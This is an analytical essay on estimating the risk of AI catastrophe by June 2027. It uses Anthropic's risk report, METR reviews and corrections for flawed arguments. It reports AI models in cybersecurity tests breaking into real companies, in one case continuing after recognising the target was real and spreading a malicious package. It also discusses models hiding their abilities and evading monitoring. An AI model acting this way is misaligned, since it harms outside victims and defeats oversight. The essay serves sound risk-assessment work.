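The argument allows for known misalignment. Anthropic had already seen its models misbehave, but judged that they were mostly trying too hard to complete their tasks and that the expected harm was low. For misalignment it had not seen, Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models, its tests, and the number of things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. It also expected that a harmful model would make many attempts, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one in time for staff to respond.

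Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The lack of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any if the models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. Monitoring would also be less likely to prevent harm if they have it, so several factors in the table are correlated and would all be too low at once. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail in this case.

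Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice everything it expects to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases, which the company at first overlooked, in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, because ruling out the dangers Anthropic thought of does not rule out the rest. This objection seems hard to answer. The post on the risk model similarly finds that Anthropic's case for the list being sufficient amounts to having tried its best to think of pathways.

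Taken at face value, the claims implied that the risk from the eight pathways was "very low". Anthropic rated it "low" instead because it had become less certain. The adjustment is sensible, but neither term has a number attached, so an estimator can't put Anthropic's rating into the product. The rating also covers only models that existed in July, while the running estimate depends on systems that may appear by June 2027. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities or behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

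METR has reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic also made the 2025 capability argument that the running estimate adapts. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The review is useful evidence about the quality of the argument but weaker evidence about the models, because the reviewers depended on Anthropic's account of them.

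### What crossing a threshold changes

The other review deals with the risk that AI automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been willing to challenge the company before, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

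Under Anthropic's current policy, as Cotra describes it, a model crosses the threshold when overall AI progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The published August report estimated a speed-up of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and describing a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

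Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, according to a news report carried by Webull. A saturated test no longer registers improvements, so it can't show that a model is still below a threshold. By early November Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it probably already had.

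The risk is practically the same at 1.97 as at 2.03. A company needs a fixed line to commit to acting when progress reaches it, but someone estimating a probability should adjust the estimate gradually as the evidence changes. Mowshowitz adds that companies can move the line, and expects them to do so if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic had already reworded this threshold in its policy before it published the August report. The underlying measurements are therefore more informative than whether a model has crossed the line.

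Still, a threshold can mark the point where an argument for safety stops working. Once a system may be strong enough to cause a catastrophe, the answer depends on what the system wants and how good the safeguards are. In the running estimate, certainty that a capable system exists would replace the 9% with 100%, and the probability of catastrophe would become

$$1 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1\%$$

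This is 11 times the original estimate, and a serious risk for an event that could kill 100 million people. It still leaves a 99.9% chance of no such catastrophe in the window. Someone who thinks crossing the capability threshold makes catastrophe *likely* must believe that the chance of an attempt is much higher than 5% and the chance that it succeeds is much higher than 2%.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold is less directly related to a catastrophe, because it concerns the speed of research and not the ability to cause one. Crossing it mainly raises the chance that a dangerous ability will arrive soon. If an estimator therefore raised the probability of a capable system from 9% to 15%, for example, the product would rise from 0.009% to 0.015%. The increase could be greater if faster research also left less time for safety testing, which might make both an attempt and its success more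 likely.

Forecasters have estimated a similar update for a different danger, epidemics caused by people. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates assuming that AI models had reached certain test results by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

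The experts thought that crossing this threshold would multiply the risk by five, but that even then there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic that year. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts should therefore have either raised their estimates to about 1.5% straight away or concluded that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

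Safeguards changed the forecasts almost as much as the abilities did. The median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

The study is about misuse, so its factor of five does not apply to autonomous catastrophes. Some people already want to cause mass death, and an AI system that gives them the skill they lack removes one of their main obstacles. In the autonomous case, it is uncertain whether an AI system with the necessary skill would have a motive to cause mass death. The event in the study is also much smaller, with 100,000 deaths instead of 100 million. In both cases, motive and safeguards limit how much a new ability adds to the risk.

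## Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong

The running estimate of 0.009% depends on the reasoning behind it being right. For very small probabilities, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter more than the estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to allow for that chance.

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe $X$ is one in a billion. That is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

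$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the last product, or *flaw term*, is one in a million. The full probability is then about 1,000 times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation. For an argument that a catastrophe is impossible, the original estimate is zero, so the flaw term is the full probability.

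The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. A flaw term of 0.001% doubles an estimate of 0.001% but only raises an estimate of 10% to about 10.001%. The correction also matters only when the stakes are high. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is worth much more thought than the same chance of a house fire.

A mistake in the argument could have made the original estimate too high or too low. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more, so on average the correction raises it. If the original estimate is close to 100%, the correction lowers it for the same reason.

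### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish three parts of an argument that can fail. The *theory* is the general background knowledge the argument relies on, the *model* is the way it applies that knowledge to the case, and the *calculation* is the working that produces the number. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the theory, a model that specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation of their paths. The theory and model only have to be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for many asteroids but not for electrons in an atom.

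If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

This assumes that calculation errors are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. With illustrative values of 99%, 97% and 99%, the argument has a 95% chance of being sound.

History has examples of all three failures. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory left out the additional heat produced by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about, so his estimate was far too low. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost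 a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another used metric ones.

*Parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a number inside the model, such as the asteroid's mass, is separate from these three kinds of failure. An estimator can handle it by trying a range of values. The running estimate, for example, uses doubling times for AI systems' time horizons that range from very short to very long. But no range of doubling times will help if time horizons on software tasks are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, which would be a failure of theory. Putting the threshold at a month when it is really a week would be a failure of the model, and adding up the doublings wrongly would be a failure of calculation.

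Risk analysts often divide uncertainty into only model and parameter uncertainty. Ord and colleagues think this is too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic errors and the chance that the background theory is wrong.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Their test case was particle physics. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. One proposed danger was a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Another was a microscopic black hole that would grow by swallowing the planet.

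The standard argument that particle colliders are safe is less conclusive than it sounds. It points out that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, and that these collisions are at least as energetic as those in a collider. But a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever the collision produces moves off at great speed and may pass harmlessly through the Moon. When two beams meet head-on, they can produce something slow enough to remain on Earth.

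Dar, De Rujula and Heinz dealt with this problem in a 1999 paper on an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would eventually absorb them. Strangelets that could destroy a planet could also destroy stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often such strangelets can form. They put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

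The argument for that number has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. They do not calculate a corrected risk for RHIC, but if we use the one in 1,000 chance of disaster from their general example, the risk of disaster from a flawed argument would be three in a million, or 1,500 times the published limit.

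The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived. The correction did not reveal a danger. Their new limit was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original.

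There was no official probability to correct for black holes at the LHC. The main analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, concluded only that there was no risk of any significance. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference. Nobody can be nearly that sure that an argument contains no mistake, so such a number is almost useless for estimating the overall risk.

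Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the stakes. The Earth's destruction would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, a limit chosen for illustration, then

$$P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}) \le \frac{1{,}000}{6.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

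Ord put the overall chance of an LHC disaster at between one in 10,000 and one in a million, according to a correction appended to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. An earlier Practical Ethics blog post by Ord, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, cited a quoted risk of about one in 50 million for strangelets. Ord's overall estimate is 50 to 5,000 times higher, though it covers every kind of disaster. In the post, Ord distrusted the quoted odds mainly because physicists already knew their theories were incomplete, since relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and were building the LHC partly to learn more.

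### How critics replied

Mangano objected at the conference that anyone could attach the same one in 1,000 chance of error to any activity. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival. When Reason's correspondent Ronald Bailey asked for another example of such an experiment, Ord could not think of one.

Readers made a similar objection in the comments on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper. One invented the "pencilet", a theory that dropping a pencil could turn all matter into pencil. If the physicists who reject this theory have a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the theory has a one in ten chance of being true if they are, then dropping a pencil has a one in 100,000 chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They argue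 that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

A simpler answer is that one in ten is an absurd value. Another reader pointed out that a flaw in the proof that the LHC is safe would not make the LHC dangerous. The formula already allows for this, because it multiplies the chance of a flaw by the chance of disaster given a flaw. But the objection counts against the paper's reluctance to go below 0.15%. Most mistakes in a physics paper have nothing to do with whether the planet survives, and the one mistake experts found in the RHIC argument was harmless.

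Bailey was unpersuaded for a different reason, citing the cosmic ray record and Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in a trillion. The cosmic ray record is good evidence, but the limit does not resolve Ord's concern. It too holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that argument depends on a complex model of when planets formed.

A column in Physics World called the appeal to "unknown unknowns" a fallacy, comparing it to Chicken Little announcing that the sky is falling because an acorn *could have* hit her. The criticism is fair if someone treats a bare possibility as evidence of danger, but less fair to the formula, which can be used with any probability of disaster, however small.

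Another of Schneier's readers objected that nobody can measure either the chance that an argument has a flaw or the chance of disaster if it does. That seems true, and it is the most serious limitation. The LHC's years of safe operation since then do not settle who was right, because that result was very likely even if the risk of disaster was one in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a published risk of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is still about one in ten million, or 100 times the published figure.

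### Correcting the AI estimates

In *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*, Jurkovic raised an estimate of under 2% to about 3% to allow for unknown unknowns, without showing how the extra point arose. One way to reproduce it is to suppose that the argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, and that if it was, an AI system had a 12% chance of crossing the capability threshold within six months:

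$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 1.8\% + 1.2\% = 3\%$$

Other pairs give the same corrected total. For example, a 5% chance that the argument is flawed goes with a 22% chance of crossing the threshold if it is, and a 50% chance of a flaw goes with a 4% chance. Someone who chose the first pair would trust the argument but expect serious trouble if it failed, while someone who chose the second would hardly trust the argument but think the danger was low anyway. Giving only the corrected total hides this difference, so it is better to state both inputs.

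For the running estimate, take an illustrative 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 0.5% probability of catastrophe if it is. The result is

$$0.95 \times 0.009\% + 0.05 \times 0.5\% = 0.0086\% + 0.025\% \approx 0.034\%$$

The corrected estimate is about one in 3,000, nearly four times the uncorrected one. Three quarters of the corrected estimate comes from the flaw term. The next table shows how it changes with better information about each input.

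| Change | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.034% |
| Main argument's estimate falls tenfold, to 0.0009% | 0.026% |
| Main argument's estimate falls to zero | 0.025% |
| Chance of a flaw halves, to 2.5% | 0.021% |
| Probability if flawed halves, to 0.25% | 0.021% |

Proving that the main argument's own estimate should be zero would lower the total by only a quarter. Halving either of the other inputs would lower it by more. With these inputs, the flaw term makes up more than half of the total once the main argument gives a probability below about 0.026%. Below that point, an estimator learns little from refining the main argument, for example by measuring the doubling time more precisely, and should instead look for mistakes in the argument or consider what would follow from one.

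Safety engineers face the same limit. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. If the software handles 4,603 test emergencies without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, provided the tests resemble real emergencies. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the engineers' doubt could rise from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the original 1%, but not the 1% chance that the tests are unrealistic.

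A 5% chance of a flaw may also be optimistic. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven components of this part had to hold. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. The team thought such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future. The running estimate concerns autonomous catastrophe rather than misuse, but it also depends on several judgments about the future all being right.

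### What to believe if the argument fails

The 0.5% in the running estimate is the probability someone would give after learning that the argument was flawed, but not how. It should reflect everything else they know, including that killing 100 million people in six months is hard by any means and that AI companies monitor their systems to some extent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood deliberately take the cautious approach of assuming the worst, treating the engineers' claim as false whenever its assumptions fail. This is a mild assumption in their example, where a false claim means only that the software fails more often than once in 1,000 times. For a catastrophe, the same approach would mean that any mistake in the argument makes 100 million deaths certain. The next table applies the formula with four different fallbacks, keeping the chance of a flaw at 5%.

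| Probability if flawed | Possible source | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | AIRO's 12-month forecast, halved | 0.0088% |
| 0.055% | AIRO's forecast for 2030, spread evenly | 0.011% |
| 0.5% | The illustrative input | 0.034% |
| 100% | Assuming the worst | 5% |

Assuming the worst if the argument is flawed makes the estimate equal to the chance of a flaw, whatever the main argument concludes. At the other extreme, someone who would fall back on AIRO's 12-month forecast should lower the running estimate very slightly, because that forecast is below 0.009%. The correction moves an estimate towards the fallback, so it raises the estimate only if the fallback is higher.

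To justify a fallback as high as 0.5%, an estimator has to take seriously some flaws that affect the chances of an attempt and of its success, as well as the chance that a capable system exists. One such flaw would be overlooking that an AI system can hide both its abilities and its aims. A mistake about capabilities alone would not be enough, because even certainty that a capable system exists would raise the running estimate only to 0.1%.

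One way to choose the fallback is to average over kinds of flaw. Suppose that half of possible flaws would leave the estimate at 0.009%, 40% would raise it to 0.1%, and 10% would raise it to 4.5%. The average is then just under 0.5%, and about nine tenths of it comes from the rarest and worst kind. The fallback therefore depends mostly on how severe and how common the estimator thinks the worst flaws are. These weights are also guesses, but they are easier to criticise than an unexplained 0.5%.

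An estimator also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The flaw term is for mistakes that the main calculation does not cover. The running estimate already gives some weight to a one-month threshold and to doubling times much shorter than the recent trend, so neither possibility belongs in the flaw term.

### When a second argument helps

Any argument may be wrong, but a second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance that the conclusion is wrong too. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail for black holes made in a collider to cause a disaster. First, according to several physical theories, microscopic black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate or quickly lose their electric charge, any dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it already. Third, if they did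 not evaporate but did lose their charge, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. In the running estimate, a second independent argument for the same 0.009% would cut the flaw term from 0.025% to about 0.001%, and the total from 0.034% to about 0.010%. Refining the original argument could not improve the estimate nearly as much.

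The improvement nearly disappears if the arguments share an assumption. Suppose each argument still has a 5% chance of being flawed, but 4 percentage points of that come from a shared assumption. If that assumption is false, both arguments fail, so the chance that both are flawed is just over 4%. The total then falls only to about 0.029%.

Arguments about AI can easily overlap in this way. An estimator might support the capability argument with a second one, that the developer's monitoring would catch a dangerous system in time. Both depend on developers being able to see what their systems can do, so a system that deliberately underperformed on tests and evaded monitoring could make both arguments fail. An argument about how long it physically takes to kill 100 million people would overlap less, because it does not depend on test results, but it does not apply if permanent loss of control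 counts as the catastrophe.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much a second argument raises confidence in a reliability claim, depending on how often both arguments' assumptions are false. In their example, each argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and would leave 10% doubt even if its assumption were true. One argument alone gives 81% confidence. Adding the other raises this to 89.1% if both assumptions are false only 1% of the time, and to 85.5% if both are false 5% of the time. If the assumptions always fail together, confidence stays at 81%.

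They doubt that full independence is common. Finding one assumption false suggests that people do not understand the system well, which is a reason to doubt the other too. It may be possible to choose a second argument to avoid the known weaknesses of the first, though it will probably have its own.

Uncertainty about independence does not make a second argument worthless, although one method of calculation can make it look that way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider a software claim on which testing leaves 5% doubt and automated analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two are adequately diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. But testing alone already gave 95%, and adding evidence that supports a claim should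 not make anyone less sure of it. The drop occurs because the multiplication gives no credit at all to the case where the arguments overlap. Falling back on testing alone in that case gives

$$0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% \approx 99\%$$

Different checks also catch different mistakes. A second team that repeats the same calculation may find an arithmetic error, but it will repeat any error in the theory. Ord and colleagues also recommend using independent theories and models, and having one team assess the risk objectively while another argues that it is real, with each criticising the other's work. Ord gave a similar answer on Practical Ethics when Anders Sandberg asked what CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, should do differently. Ord wanted CERN to be open about what its safety case depended on and to ask scientists to challenge it, rather than to produce a more precise number.

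## How large the allowance for unknown unknowns should be

The corrected estimate of 0.034% assumes a 5% chance that the main argument is flawed and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if it is. To choose the first figure, an estimator can look at records from several other fields of how often careful people have been wrong.

### Mistakes in published work

Ord and colleagues base their error rate on retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper. The raw rate in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, was about six in 100,000 papers. But leading journals receive more scrutiny, and one statistical model estimated that if every journal received that much, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers. Ord and colleagues use 0.1% in their main example and consider it optimistic, because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, only 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002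 were for honest mistakes, and fraud is less of a concern when estimators check their own argument.

Analysts make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a 0.1% chance of a mistake per simple calculation. At that rate, if the running estimate takes 20 calculations, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%.

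Other records show much higher error rates. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Audits found mistakes in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Most of these mistakes probably changed nothing important, whereas the correction formula uses the probability of a mistake big enough to undermine the conclusion. For an argument as well checked as a paper in a leading journal, a 1% chance of such a mistake seems reasonable. An argument about what AI will do by next June depends more on judgment, so we should assume a higher chance.

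### Error bars that were too narrow

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published 1986) examined how well physicists had judged their own accuracy when measuring quantities such as the speed of light. It counted how often a newer, more precise value fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. If the old error bars were right and the errors followed a bell curve, this would happen 2% of the time, but it reportedly happened 7% of the time.

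People do worse when they state ranges from judgment alone. In typical experiments, experts and lay people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, but 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside them.

This record is most useful for widening the ranges in the main calculation. The running estimate gives the doubling time of AI time horizons a log standard deviation of 0.5, which is the kind of judgment the record covers. Raising the standard deviation to 1 increases the chance that a capable system exists by June 2027 from 9% to about 19%, and the uncorrected estimate from 0.009% to 0.019%.

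### Reactors, a shuttle and a bomb

Nuclear engineers have long used *probabilistic risk assessment* to predict rare disasters. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compared such predictions with history. For three newer designs, the industry predicted one to seven core-damage accidents per ten million reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and eight had suffered core damage, including three at Fukushima. That is a rate of one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, which is 700 to 5,000 times what the industry predicted for the newer designs.

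The comparison is unfair to the newer designs, because the accidents happened in older reactors. Raju allowed for reactors becoming safer over time and still found the predictions wildly implausible, but assumed an improvement of at most a factor of 50. That is too little to explain a 700-fold gap, so the calculation could hardly have supported the makers' predictions. Raju's tables also contain small errors, such as dating the Three Mile Island accident to 1977 instead of 1979, but these don't affect the basic comparison.

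Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, defend the models on behalf of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They object that worldwide accident statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable and ignore decades of changes. For American reactors alone, they estimate a rate of about three core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, based on one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Risk assessments of operating American plants average about 0.5 per 10,000, so the gap is only a factor of six. Even that gap is uncertain because the observed rate rests on a single accident. The 90% range for that rate runs from 0.1 to eight per 10,000, so the models could be right or even slightly pessimistic.

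Fukushima shows how such models can fail. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. The running estimate is also a product of several factors, so an overlooked cause that affected more than one of them could make the estimate far too low.

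Engineers call the risk from whatever a model leaves out *completeness uncertainty*. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides it into known and unknown omissions. When analysts knowingly leave something out, because they have no method for it or expect it to be negligible, they can use a cautious calculation to check that it is small. For unknown omissions, the regulator relies on safety margins and typically does not give a number. That is sensible for a regulator, who can require another generator or a higher sea wall, but it is less helpful to someone who has to give a probability.

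Some omissions have turned out to be large. Early nuclear risk assessments covered only reactors at full power. Around 1990, a French study found that the risk during shutdown or low power could be comparable, in which case the earlier models had missed about half the plant's risk. Other errors overstated the risk. Siu and colleagues note that experts' early guesses of how often accident sequences begin were higher than the rates later found in the data.

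More dramatic failures are easy to find, but it is hard to work out from them how often estimates fail, because people remember the estimates that failed and rarely write about those that held up. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA's official estimate before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, which suggests the estimate was too low by a factor of thousands.

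The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, has the same problem, although in this case we also know how related predictions turned out. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as six to seven megatons, and Brookings gives it as five to six. The test yielded 15 megatons, two to three times as much. The laboratory made this mistake even though it had the relevant expertise and knew the stakes were high.

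Castle Bravo was one of six explosions in the series. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* reports that two of the devices yielded more than twice the prediction, while a third, Koon, yielded far less than predicted. Three of the six predictions were therefore badly wrong, but the two that were too low were off by a factor of two or three. An error of that size would matter much less in an estimate of 0.009% than errors as large as those in the reactor and shuttle examples.

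### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored much sooner than predictions of reactor accidents, and recent ones have mostly been too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the round that began on 20 April 2026, participants forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best published figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

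The public's median forecast for December had therefore already come true, and the experts' had nearly come true with more than seven months left. Part of the error came from the 1.5-hour starting point, which was out of date before the survey began because METR had tested the model in March.

The experts' forecasting error has probably grown since. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is a time horizon at 50% success. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, 40 hours corresponds to a little under eight hours at 80% success, more than twice what the experts forecast for the end of 2026. The median expert saw an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Counting from 1.5 hours, the experts expected about 1.2 doublings by December, and the true number would be about 2.4.

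Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in mathematics too. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and AI experts about a 9% chance, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. METR's upper limit for time horizons in April 2026 and Cotra's forecast for the end of the year also proved too low, and Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated recent progress.

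A single fact, that AI progress sped up, could explain most of these errors, so they are not independent. They are also errors about speed and belong in the doubling time rather than the flaw term, and the running estimate already includes the surprises up to November. Still, repeated surprises suggest that forecasters do not understand AI very well, which makes it more likely that they have also missed something unrelated to speed.

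### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

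In six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them, at a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
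- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar severity.

Published threat models had not focused on this route. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published before the disclosures, dealt with AI agents *intentionally* causing harm *within* an AI company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But the incidents started in an outside supplier's tests, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic acknowledged that tests with only fictional targets could appear low-risk, and wrote that "we need to change how we model such threats".

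Analysts could have imagined this route, though, because misconfigured networks are common. Anthropic thinks that checking the connections before the tests would have helped reveal the problem. In the nuclear engineers' terms, this seems closer to a known danger that analysts had left out than to a true unknown. An estimator could have included it by asking which ordinary mistakes might connect a dangerous model to the internet. A model can also reach the internet without any mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it access.

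The incidents provide little evidence about whether AI could kill 100 million people. The harm was unauthorised access and stolen data, and the models mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. None of the models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape its test environment. The incidents provide more evidence about whether companies would contain a dangerous system or notice it in time. One misunderstanding undermined the isolation of many tests at once, much as the tsunami disabled the generators. The January incident went unnoticed until August, longer than the six-month window, and the two victims that Anthropic first managed to contact had not detected the break-ins either.

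They also provide some evidence about the 5% chance of an attempt, which includes cases where a system recklessly pursues an ordinary goal, as Opus 4.7 did on a small scale. The newest model stopped, which is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

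### Reasons for a small allowance

Estimators can overlook safeguards as well as dangers. In the PyPI case, the library's own security systems removed the malicious package without Anthropic's help. An AI system attempting a catastrophe would probably run into many obstacles that no estimator had listed, including incompatible software, suspicious bank staff and its own mistakes.

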